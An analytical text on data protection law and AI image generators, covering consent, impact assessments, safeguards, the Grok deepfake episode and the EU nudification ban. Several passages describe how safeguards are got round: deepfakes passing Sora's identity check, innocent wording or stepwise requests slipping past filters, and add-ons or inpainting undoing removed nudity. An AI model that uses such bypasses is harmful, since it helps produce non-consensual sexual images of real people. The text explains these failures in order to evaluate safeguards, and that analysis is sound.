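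The EU may soon state in the GDPR that companies can process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The member states' negotiating position of October 2026 includes this rule as a new Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers already rely on this ground, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents start-ups, wanted a clear legal basis for training and welcomed the European Commission's earlier version.

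In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and says it would automatically assume that a company's interest overrides people's rights. That may overstate the effect, because the ground the article refers to has a balancing test, which a court could still apply. noyb argues more convincingly that the safeguards the member states added, including a reference to the right to object, would apply anyway. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so developers still have to work with the existing rules.

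### The privacy cost of checking identity

The simplest way to check for consent is a box the user ticks to confirm that everyone in the photograph has agreed. It collects no extra data, but it is unlikely to stop someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a colleague, because they can tick it falsely.

For a stronger check, the company can ask the user for a selfie or identity document and compare it with the uploaded photograph. But it then has to analyse the face of everyone whose picture a user uploads, including the strangers it is trying to protect. Emailing the depicted person for permission avoids face matching, but gives the company a stranger's email address and a record of what the user wanted to do with the stranger's picture.

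Collections of identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity photographs of about 70,000 users. A company can reduce the risk by matching faces on the user's device, or by keeping only the result of the check.

The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra data just to identify people it doesn't otherwise need to identify. The EDPB repeats this rule in its draft on scraping. The rule is a reasonable argument against requiring ID for edits such as background changes, but it doesn't give the company a lawful ground for generating a fake nude. For most general-purpose services, refusing risky edits probably intrudes less on privacy than identifying every user.

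### Services in which people enrol their own likeness

Some services ask people to enrol before anyone can generate their likeness. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, users could make a "cameo" by recording a short video, which the app used to check their identity and copy their face and voice. They then chose whether only they, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone could put them in videos. At launch, the app rejected uploaded photorealistic images of people, which users could otherwise have easily used to get around enrolment.

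This is much better evidence of consent than a ticked box, though it isn't proof. The security company Reality Defender said it used deepfakes to get past the identity check within a day of the launch. A real person can also enrol under pressure from a partner.

Consent to appear in videos does not cover every video. Someone who lets everyone use their likeness may accept a video of themselves riding a dinosaur but object to one that shows them endorsing a politician. Within about a week, OpenAI let users add written restrictions, for example against appearing in political videos. Such restrictions bring the consent closer to meeting the GDPR's requirement that it be specific, if the model follows them.

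Cameo users could see every video they appeared in, including other people's drafts, and could remove a video or withdraw permission at any time. The GDPR requires withdrawal to be as easy as giving consent. Withdrawal does not retroactively make earlier videos unlawful, but if the company has no other ground for keeping them and the original recording, the person can ask it to erase them. Neither the person nor the company can recall copies that others have already downloaded. PIPEDA also lets people withdraw consent, subject to legal or contractual restrictions and reasonable notice.

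Enrolment establishes consent only for people who sign up, so the service must still block images of everyone else by default.

### How the law protects journalism, art and satire

Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to allow exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work where these are necessary. Without exemptions, a consent requirement would let a minister block any unflattering picture of themselves by refusing consent. The exemptions vary between countries.

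The journalism exemption can also cover people who aren't professional journalists. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice held that it could cover a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube, if his only purpose was to inform the public. The Court added that not everything people publish online is journalism.

European courts also give satire wide protection. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that showed public figures, including a politician, in sexual acts. The artist had put newspaper photographs of their faces on painted bodies. The Court ruled by four votes to three that Austria had violated freedom of expression by banning the painting's exhibition. But nobody could have mistaken the painting for a photograph of a real event, so the ruling gives less support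 to a realistic deepfake.

The company that runs the generator has a weaker claim to these exemptions than the satirist. Under PIPEDA, selling subscriptions counts against it. In the UK, the controller must reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest, and a company would struggle to form that belief about a picture it has not looked at. But the legitimate interests test also covers the interests of third parties, so the company can include its users' freedom to mock politicians when it applies the test.

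### A realistic satirical video of a minister

On 6 November 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of AI-generated posts about Rekha Gupta, the city's chief minister. According to her lawsuit, the opposition Aam Aadmi Party had used its official accounts to portray her as a liquor vendor and to mock a supposed scheme called "Ghar Ghar Theka", roughly "a liquor shop in every home". According to webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026), one video showed her serving drinks to men at night amid a brawl, set to romantic music.

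Justice Manoj Jain accepted that politicians must expect criticism and humour, but he ordered the removal of six posts. His main reasons were that the videos were a "near-perfect imitation" that could make viewers think Gupta really sold liquor, and that they attacked her dignity. The order is provisional, and the court listed the case for further consideration on 4 December.

The first reason is stronger but not conclusive. A realistic video can mislead people in a way that a cartoon can't, but few viewers would expect a head of government to pour drinks during a brawl. The second reason has no clear limit, because most good satire damages its target's dignity.

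The same court had been more tolerant in July. Justice Subramonium Prasad ruled that politicians must put up with political humour, as Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Politicians Must Tolerate Political Humour; Satirical Criticism Not Necessarily Defamation*. He declined to order a blanket removal of posts about the politician Raghav Chadha and had only five "profane and vulgar" ones taken down, according to Scroll.in's *‘Can politicians be so sensitive?’* (2026).

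False allegations of fact are easier to judge. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes alleging that the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family had profited illegally from a fuel programme (The Pioneer, *'Such Material Has No Place'*, 2026). At the other extreme, millions of people watched a generated video that showed Kerala's chief minister dancing but accused him of nothing (Open Magazine, *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced*, 2026).

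Gupta's case concerned defamation and dignity, so it doesn't settle how data protection law would treat the videos. If a European party had posted them, they would be her personal data and the party would be a controller. The party could invoke its country's exemption for expression, or argue that it had a legitimate interest in criticising alcohol policy. Gupta's high office and the videos' focus on public policy would both favour the party.

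The party would find it harder to explain why it needed near-perfect realism when a drawing or an obviously artificial video could make the same point. A label that stays in the frame when people share the video would remove much of this difficulty, and the video would then probably be lawful in most of Europe. Without a label, its lawfulness is likely to depend on whether ordinary viewers would take the scene literally.

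The generator's operator has to decide whether to make a picture before it knows the caption or the audience. If it refused all pictures of politicians, it would block much legitimate satire. Refusing only sexual pictures of them would be easier to defend, but would probably have let the party make the liquor videos.

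## Assess the risks before launch

An operator can't judge each picture by hand, so it has to settle most of these questions when it designs the feature. The GDPR often requires it to do so in a written data protection impact assessment, which the controller must complete before starting any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that the assessment replaced an older system of notifying regulators in advance. Controllers now judge their own plans, and a regulator may see the result only after something has gone wrong.

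### What the assessment must contain

Under Article 35, the controller must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the measures that address those risks. For an image generator, the description should cover what happens to a photograph from upload to deletion and every place where the result may appear. To assess necessity, the controller considers whether a less intrusive product would serve the same purpose. For example, an app for brightening holiday photos does not need to accept instructions about what people are wearing.

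The law prescribes no format for the assessment. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a consultation version, offers one, and Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes a pending EU proposal that could make a common template and method binding. The EDPB template separates risks that exist even when everything works as designed from risks that come from faults, mistakes or malicious users. This distinction is useful because a company that looked only for bugs and attackers would miss the harm an automatic public reply can do when it works as designed.

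The controller rates each risk by its likelihood and severity, first with the measures already planned and then with any it has added. The EDPB notes that a risk of very severe harm can be unacceptable even if the harm is unlikely. The controller then abandons the plan, consults the regulator, or goes ahead, with or without stated conditions.

The company must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". A customer survey wouldn't reach most of the people in the pictures, so a charity that supports victims of image abuse could probably tell the company more.

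### When it is compulsory

Article 35 always requires an assessment in three situations: automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A general-purpose image editor may fall under the second, because fake nudes probably count as sensitive data. The company could answer that it bans such pictures and doesn't plan to make any.

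The duty to assess risks applies whenever a high risk is likely. EU regulators use nine criteria to decide this, and processing that meets two of them will usually need an assessment. An image editor open to the public typically meets at least three, since it uses innovative technology, works on a large scale and handles photographs of children. An estate agent who uses a generator to furnish pictures of empty rooms probably doesn't need one.

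A business that adds a developer's generator to its own app normally has to write the assessment as controller. If the developer is its processor, the developer must help, for instance by supplying test results. Training a model may also require an assessment. In September 2024 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried one out for its language model PaLM 2 (Simmons & Simmons, *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

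If a high risk remains after all the measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. It can also use its ordinary powers, including the power to impose a ban. A controller that skips a compulsory assessment or consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

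In early 2026 the UK regulator fined Reddit £14.47 million, partly because the company had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025, according to The DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026). Reddit had also failed to show a lawful ground for using the data of children under 13, so we can't tell how much of the fine was for the missing assessment. Having an assessment isn't enough either. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in its assessment and was still fined under Article 35, as Rijo reports.

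Other signatories of the joint statement apply different rules. Quebec requires companies to carry out a privacy impact assessment when they buy, develop or overhaul an information system that handles personal information. Brazil's authority can demand an assessment, but had issued no dedicated regulation on them by November 2026. Hong Kong's authority recommends them. Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, doesn't expressly require them.

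The Canadian commissioner used the faults in the Grok assessments as evidence that the companies' purpose was inappropriate. He did not find that the late assessment was a violation in itself, although a law firm's article on Mondaq says he treated it as one. The article's advice to assess a tool before launch and test it against foreseeable misuse is still sound.

### Data protection by design and by default

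Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a product when they decide how it will work, and to maintain that protection afterwards. They may consider cost and the state of the art as well as the risks. The impact assessment identifies the risks, and Article 25 obliges the company to change the product to address them. This duty applies even if the company doesn't need a formal assessment.

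Under the same article, a product's default settings should limit it to the data it needs for each purpose, and should not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". An account that automatically posts edited photographs in public threads seems to conflict with this rule, because the user who tags the account has intervened but the woman in the photograph hasn't. A company could argue that "the individual" means the user, but the rule makes more sense if it means the person the data is about.

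### Where X's and xAI's assessments failed

X Corp. had assessed the risks of Aurora, the image model that Grok started using in December 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. updated that assessment for Grok Imagine only in March 2026, eight months after its launch and two months after the investigation began. Before launching Grok Imagine in July 2025, X Corp. should have assessed how much more damaging fake nudes would be with a model that kept faces more recognisable.

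The update also mentioned an incident response protocol without describing it. X Corp. wrote that the December events "evidences the effectiveness" of this protocol. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures. A useful entry would have stated who can switch the feature off and how many reports would oblige them to do so.

xAI assessed Grok in general but not the public @Grok account. It told the commissioner that the account involved no "new data processing as such" and was only another way to reach existing services. He accepted that the data were the same, but thought the account needed its own assessment because everyone with access to the thread can see the result.

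He was right about the audience, and xAI's explanation would be weaker still under the GDPR, where publishing a picture counts as processing. But the GDPR lets a controller cover similar operations in one assessment if they present similar risks. xAI could perhaps have added a chapter on @Grok to its existing assessment, as long as the chapter covered who would see each picture and whether anyone could stop it before it was published.

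The commissioner cited the "Edit Image" button as proof of the heightened risk on X, although it led to Grok's own website. The button still needed assessing because it put an editing tool beside other people's photographs.

xAI did foresee malicious use. Its assessment acknowledged that someone could generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its other safeguards, xAI relied on a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace abusers to an account and ban them. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

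That limit could do little on X, where everyone who tags @Grok already has an account. The rating also assumed that the safeguards would work. xAI should have asked what evidence it had for that, and what would happen to the people depicted if the safeguards failed. Even if xAI had good reason to think such pictures would be rare, the severity of the harm counted against calling the risk low.

xAI also did not consider that large numbers of ordinary users, rather than just a few determined "bad actors", might make these pictures. It could not fairly have been expected to predict the millions that followed, but simple arithmetic would have shown the risk. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada as of April 2025. If one in a thousand of them tried to undress somebody each day, and filters stopped 99% of the attempts, about 88 pictures a day would still get through in Canada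 alone.

The commissioner recommended that within six months both companies set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products. The companies agreed and said they already had such processes.

### What the Irish regulator has seen in companies' documents

The Irish Data Protection Commission reviews many AI products before launch through voluntary talks with companies, which it likens to a regulatory sandbox. Between 2021 and 2025, it reviewed about 180 products and services, along with thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these reviews ended in recommendations, and the regulator concludes that companies should approach it early. However, X is one of the companies it supervises, so contact with a regulator doesn't guarantee a safe launch.

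Transparency problems featured in 72% of the Irish regulator's supervision decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had deliberately withheld information, arguing for example that fraudsters could evade a detection system they knew about. The regulator answered that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. An image generator company might similarly want to hide how its filters work, but it can keep the details confidential and still disclose that it analyses every uploaded photograph.

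The regulator also warned companies against relying on notices that are hard to find, don't address users, or belong to features people don't use. An impact assessment that only cites the privacy policy is open to all three criticisms. The assessment should record where each notice appears and who will see it before the processing starts.

The EDPB template would expose other common weaknesses. Controllers using it mark every measure as planned, partly implemented or implemented, and a measure counts as implemented only if there is evidence that it works in the live product. The template also has a field for what the assessment leaves out and why. If xAI had filled in that field before launch, it would have had to justify the omission of @Grok in writing.

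### Worked example: an edit button on a social network

Suppose a social network with ten million daily users plans to put an edit button under every photograph. A user types an instruction, the network's model makes the picture, and only that user sees it unless they post it. The plan includes a filter for sexual requests.

The feature affects the people who posted the photographs and everyone else in them, including children and people without an account. It also affects the users whose instructions the network stores and the moderators who have to look at reported pictures.

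The network scores likelihood from 1 (less than once a year across the whole service) to 4 (every day), and severity from 1 (annoyance) to 4 (lasting harm that is hard to undo). It multiplies the two and treats any result above 8 as high. The scores below are illustrative.

| Misuse | Free instructions, private result | Free instructions, automatic public reply | Preset edits, private result | Preset edits, automatic public reply |
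|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a colleague | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Sexualising a child | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Showing a mayor on a beach during a flood | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

A better filter alone wouldn't make the original plan acceptable. If one user in a thousand tries to create an undressed image of someone each day and the filter stops 99% of attempts, about 100 images a day still get through, so the likelihood rating stays at 4.

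The network therefore replaces free instructions with preset changes to lighting and background, which are enough for its stated purpose of improving photographs. It disables the button on pictures that appear to show children and puts a permanent label on every changed background. It also gives a named manager the power to switch the feature off at any hour. Presets are dull, and the product team may complain, but the network can reconsider free instructions when it has evidence that its safeguards work. Gathering that evidence is a separate and harder exercise.

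The main remaining risk is a misleading background, such as the beach behind the mayor, which the network rates as low. The risk to the child scores just as low, but multiplying likelihood by severity can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. The network should therefore treat that risk separately and launch only if its tests produce no sexualised result. It then has no high remaining risk and doesn't need to consult the regulator. If it had insisted on free-form instructions and couldn't bring the scores down, it would have had to consult the regulator or drop the plan, though consultation couldn't make sexual pictures of children lawful.

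Article 35 requires a review at least when the risk changes, so the assessment should name the changes that will reopen it. These include a new image model, a return to free-form instructions, and a change in who sees the result, which is the easiest to overlook.

Suppose that four months after launch, the product team proposes posting every edited picture automatically as a reply to the original. The model, data and presets would stay the same, but the mayor's constituents would see the beach picture before anyone could check it, and each reply would show other users how to make their own. The score would rise from 4 to 9, which is high on the network's scale. The simplest remedy is to keep results private until the user chooses to post them, which adds one click.

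## Build safeguards and show that they work

The joint statement calls for "robust" safeguards but sets no test for them. A company can put safeguards at several points, from the training data to the published picture. Each safeguard misses some abuse, so large services usually combine several. Measuring how much abuse still gets through is harder, because a filter that looks strict in a demonstration can fail hundreds of times a day in use.

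### Filter the training data

A developer can remove harmful pictures from the training data before training a model. Ding and colleagues name several widely used image collections, including LAION-5B, in which researchers found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known child sexual abuse material. Training data can limit what a model is able to produce. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, couldn't produce nude pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

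A model trained without any images of nudity should draw nude bodies badly. It will also be worse at life drawing and medical illustration, which is one reason developers hesitate to remove all nudity from the training data.

Removing only the illegal pictures is not enough. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered the training data. This is probably because generators combine things they have learned separately, so a model trained on images of children and images of nude adults may be able to merge the two.

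Other people can also undo the filtering if the developer publishes the model's weights. Hobbyists train add-on files that can add back what the developer left out. Mai and colleagues cite a study of public hosting platforms that found 35,000 model variants capable of making non-consensual images. They also warn about "unlearning", in which a developer tries to remove a concept from a finished model. A model that seems to have unlearned nudity may produce it again when used to repaint part of an existing picture (inpainting).

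### Check requests and uploaded photographs

Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google block requests to show someone naked or in a sexual act, but that people can get round these blocks. The simplest filters look for forbidden words, while better ones use a language model to assess the user's intent.

Both kinds are less reliable when a request looks innocent on its own. A filter that checks only the latest message will miss a user who undresses somebody in small steps, and one that checks only text will miss what the uploaded photograph adds. SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark for video generators by Mai and colleagues, pairs texts and pictures that are harmless separately but likely to give a harmful result together. A request filter should therefore check the whole conversation and every picture in it.

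It is impossible to tell from the photograph alone whether the person in it has consented, and difficult to tell whether the person is even real. In a 2024 study that Mai and colleagues discuss, software matched synthetic faces to real faces in the training data, but human reviewers found false matches, including some in which no face was visible.

A database of celebrities would make matching easier but would protect only celebrities, leaving out many victims. In one 2026 study of the forum 4chan, 55.8% of the targets of AI nudification were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers collected their samples.

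A general-purpose service can assume, without checking, that everyone in an uploaded photograph is real and refuse any edit that undresses them. It can also treat anyone who might be under 18 as a child. This will annoy some adults who look young, but software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

None of this helps much when a user types a name and uploads nothing. The service can then refuse to make sexual pictures of any named person, and it also needs to check the finished image in case the name gets past the filter.

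### Check the finished picture

An output filter examines the picture before the user receives it, so the wording of the request doesn't matter. The filter can block a picture that shows a nude body whether the user asked for one openly, indirectly or not at all.

The company still has to define what the filter should block. A nudity detector will probably pass an image of a woman in a transparent dress or a degrading pose, and it isn't designed to detect bruises. A filter that blocks all swimwear will reject many holiday pictures. The company can reduce this problem by comparing the result with the original photograph and blocking edits that expose more of the body.

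Many services also compare pictures with lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching is good at recognising a picture that investigators have already catalogued, even after someone has resized it, so it can stop users from uploading known abuse material. It can't be the main defence against new material, because a newly generated picture isn't on any list.

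### Limit access and monitor use

A company can restrict a generator to account holders or subscribers and limit how many pictures each can make. These measures reduce the number of attempts and make abusers easier to trace, but they don't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. A subscriber can still make a fake nude if the filters fail.

Once the service is running, the operator can monitor it by checking samples of requests and pictures, following up complaints and looking for new patterns of abuse. This involves reading what users write and looking at the people they depict, so the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that X Corp. and xAI monitor for sexualised deepfakes "in a privacy protective manner", and do so regularly rather than only after an incident.

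A developer that publishes its model's weights can do much less, because it never sees the requests. Mai and colleagues suggest some indirect signs, such as download counts, the example pictures that users post and the way people modify a model. Users can falsify many of these signs, and the developer can't follow a model that moves to a private forum. An invisible watermark may show which model made a picture and can help the police work out whether a suspect created the picture or only downloaded it. Researchers disagree about whether watermarks survive when somebody retrains the model.

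### Measured performance

Few measurements of safeguards have been published, and they measure different things. In 2026 Daffalla, Chao and Zeng asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face into a nude image. According to Mai and colleagues, 70% complied and 30% refused because of some kind of guardrail. A service that refuses one request may accept the next, so the 30% is not a success rate.

OpenAI published figures from its own tests when it launched Sora in September 2025. Its safeguards stopped about 98% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless ones. Both numbers are useful because a filter could stop every sexual video by refusing all requests. But OpenAI chose the test prompts, and real users may try things that its testers did not think of.

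Even a filter that catches a high percentage of abusive requests can let many through. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, are abusive. A filter that catches 97% of those lets 300 through, and one that catches 87% lets 1,300 through. People can also try again after a refusal. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, assuming each attempt is as likely to succeed as the one before.

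| Share of abusive requests caught | Abusive pictures a day | Chance of success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,300 | 50% |
| 97% | 300 | 14% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.5% |

The real chances are probably higher because people learn from refusals, which is a good reason to limit repeated attempts as well as improve the filter.

If the filter also wrongly refuses 2% of the 990,000 legitimate requests made each day, it blocks 19,800 of them. It correctly refuses 97% of the abusive requests, or 9,700 a day, so about two-thirds of its refusals are errors. A company that automatically suspended people after a single refusal would mostly suspend innocent users.

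Adding a second filter helps, but less than its catch rate implies, because the pictures that get past the first filter are often ambiguous ones, which are also the hardest for the second to catch. An output filter that catches 90% of abusive pictures in general would be expected to reduce the 300 to 30, but if it caught only half of those 300, 150 would remain. The company therefore has to test the filters together.

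### What xAI changed in January 2026

xAI had several of these layers before the surge in sexualised images. It told the Canadian commissioner that it filtered requests and results, using classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that looked for keywords such as "child". It also moderated content and used hash lists, including the database of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Keywords and hash lists are weak against exactly what happened in December, when users described new pictures in innocent-looking words.

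On 8 January xAI stopped the @Grok account from answering requests that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, including attempts to get round its filters. It told the commissioner that it also restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers that day, although the change is usually dated to 9 January. On 14 January it extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to the chatbot inside X and to the standalone app, for both paying and non-paying users. So for six days, users could take a request that @Grok had refused to the app, where the new block did not yet apply.

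xAI also refined its classifiers. X Corp. searched for offending posts, suspended repeat offenders and issued stricter guidelines to its safety staff on 16 and 22 January, but it didn't tell the commissioner what the guidelines said.

In March, X Corp. told him that these measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. He was not satisfied, because people could still make and share non-consensual sexualised deepfakes on X, and X Corp. had not said how many violations there were before the drop. Without that figure, nobody could tell from the reduction how many remained. xAI supplied no figures to show that its changes had worked in the standalone app.

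Without the baseline, it is also impossible to tell from X Corp.'s figure why the number fell. In the example above, improving the filter from 94% to 97% reduces the abusive pictures from 600 to 300 a day. The total would fall just as much if the filter stayed at 94% and half the abusers gave up, perhaps because they didn't want to pay for a subscription or because the trend had passed.

In the AI Forensics samples, the share of pictures with people in minimal clothing had fallen by roughly four-fifths by mid-January, which suggests a bigger improvement than X Corp. reported. But the two figures measure different things, and neither is a count of people undressed without their consent.

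The companies added more safeguards after they saw the commissioner's preliminary findings. xAI said it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. It stopped non-paying users from generating pictures and videos in the app's Imagine tab and limited how much they could generate in its Chat tab. It was also checking social media for offending content and testing a system that takes the context of a request into account.

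The commissioner welcomed these steps but found that the companies had not shown that the steps worked. He had asked for results, and he pointed to company wording that described intentions instead, such as xAI's statement that a measure "aims to improve its prevention capability continually over time".

His criticism of the evidence is convincing, but his own standard is less clear, because he never said what failure rate would satisfy him. He wrote of safeguards "fully mitigating" the problem, which no filter can do if it means zero failures. A company in xAI's position could reasonably ask for a target, though its request would be stronger if it had first produced its own numbers.

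### What an auditor should ask for

The commissioner recommended an annual audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work in the standalone app, the @Grok account and the chatbot inside X. The companies agreed and also promised him quarterly reports with metrics. The value of such an audit depends on its data, so an auditor should ask for at least the following.

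- The number of abusive requests, refusals and delivered pictures, separately for each product and for the periods before and after every change. Percentages alone would repeat the problem with X Corp.'s claim.
- The definition of a violation, and whether it changed. If a company stops counting transparent clothing in February, its figures will improve in March.
- Both error rates, abusive requests that got through and legitimate ones that the filter refused.
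- Results for private individuals and for people who look young, since a good average can conceal a filter that protects mainly celebrities.
- Tests that continue over several messages and repeat failed attempts, in the main languages of the service's users.
- How long the company took to fix each weakness, and proof that it repeated the tests after every new model or feature.

The auditor should write some of the tests and keep them secret, or the company may tune its filters to pass them. The audit also needs many tests, because a filter that stops all of 300 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 abusive requests a day, that rate would let about 100 pictures through. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

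Tests can't replace checking real traffic, but a random sample would be inefficient. In the example with the 97% filter, the service delivers about 970,000 pictures a day, of which 300 are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about three abusive ones. The auditor would do better to sample heavily from edits of photographs of people and then adjust the result for the extra sampling. Human reviewers should check the pictures that software flags, because Fontana and colleagues found that the automated count in their Grok study was far too high.

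Only the operator of a private app can supply this data. Outside researchers could study @Grok because it posts in public, but they cannot do the same for xAI's standalone app, so the lack of figures for the app is more serious than a gap in the figures for X.

### The EU nudification ban

The closest binding counterpart to the joint statement's principle on safeguards is the EU nudification ban. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026 separately from the pending GDPR changes, introduced the ban. The ban applies to placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, and it covers both non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

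According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the ban in either of two situations. In the simpler one, the system is intended to make such material, as with an app advertised as an undressing tool, and safeguards are irrelevant.

The other situation can catch a general-purpose generator, and it has several conditions that must all hold:

1. Making the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features.
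2. The user can achieve it without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

A result that nobody can repeat would not meet the first condition. *AI-Generated CSAM* (INHOPE, 2026), from the international association of hotlines for reporting abuse material, stresses that the law does not ban all image generators. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

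Grok would probably have failed this test in early January 2026 if the ban had applied then. xAI had identified sexual exploitation as a risk in its own assessment, users with no technical skill reproduced the result on a huge scale, and xAI took more than ten days to introduce new technical measures. It is unclear whether Grok would pass today, because xAI has not published the evidence needed to judge and the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues sampled ended in March.

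The rule for deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system professionally, is narrower. It covers only deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A company that offers an image app under its own name will usually count as a provider, even if it rents the model from somebody else, so it can't rely on the narrower rule.

The AI Act also makes an exception for edits to pictures of adults that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act. A photographer can therefore use AI to correct the lighting in a nude portrait without asking the person pictured for separate consent under the Act, though the GDPR still applies.

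The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so a nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would risk no more than €70,000. The fines should therefore worry large companies more than small nudification businesses, for which an order to leave the market is likely to matter more.

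### Is the standard too vague, and too hard on open models?

The third condition arguably doesn't tell a company what to build. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, and the words "reasonable" and "reliably" can conflict. A filter that catches 97% of abusive requests may be as good as a company can reasonably make it and still let through 300 pictures a day.

A fixed number would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to stop improving once they reached it. The GDPR also uses open terms such as "appropriate" measures, which regulators and courts have clarified over time. The condition about correcting misuse is also fairly concrete. A provider that receives reports of a weakness and leaves it open for weeks will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are adequate, even if its average score is good.

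This reply would be stronger if companies already had final guidance. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, and invited comments until 8 January 2027. The draft explains how the bans apply and adds to the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Companies have therefore had to comply before knowing the Commission's final interpretation, and even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. In the meantime, a provider's best protection is probably a dated record of its tests, their results and the changes it made because of them.

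Developers of open models have another objection. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated systems, warned against making them liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. Köver reports that it feared this would paralyse open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Developers who publish a model for others to download can't filter every request, as those companies can on their own servers.

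Köver replies that the new rules take this into account. If someone deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the law treats the result as a new system and holds that person responsible for it. The condition about significant technical modification also protects the original developer.

That protection has limits. An ordinary user who switches off a safeguard in the settings has hardly made a significant modification, so the developer may still be responsible for what the system then produces. The developer has a good defence if the model must be retrained before it can produce fake nude images of real people. Open developers therefore have a reason to filter the training data, because that is the one safeguard users can't simply switch off.

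In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position from AlgorithmWatch. They call for full enforcement of the ban and want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that lead people to nudification tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The link was often indirect. They found manipulated pictures still online for eight members, all women, while 22 appeared on gateway pages that put a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography.

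Their evidence supports action against gateway sites more directly than stricter duties for model developers, because it shows where people can find the tools but reveals little about which models the tools run on. Holding the person who builds and advertises a nudification tool responsible seems fairer than blaming the developer of every model that person might adapt. But that person can be hard to find, especially if, as Shultz and colleagues say, most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites.

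### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Köver describes the AI Office's role as coordination, but the Commission also offers a complaint tool for systems under the office's own responsibility. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency has been in charge since the summer and has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on AI.

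Other countries are less prepared. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The ban applies in those countries anyway, because an EU regulation doesn't need a national law to take effect. The Commission says people can also enforce it directly in court, but that isn't a realistic option for someone who has no lawyer or doesn't know whom to sue, such as a teenager who finds her picture on an anonymous website.

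The Commission has also questioned the companies through which people find these tools. On the first day of the ban, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. The Commission itself enforces the Act against the largest services. If an app store removes a tool, far fewer people will come across it, even when nobody can find its owner.

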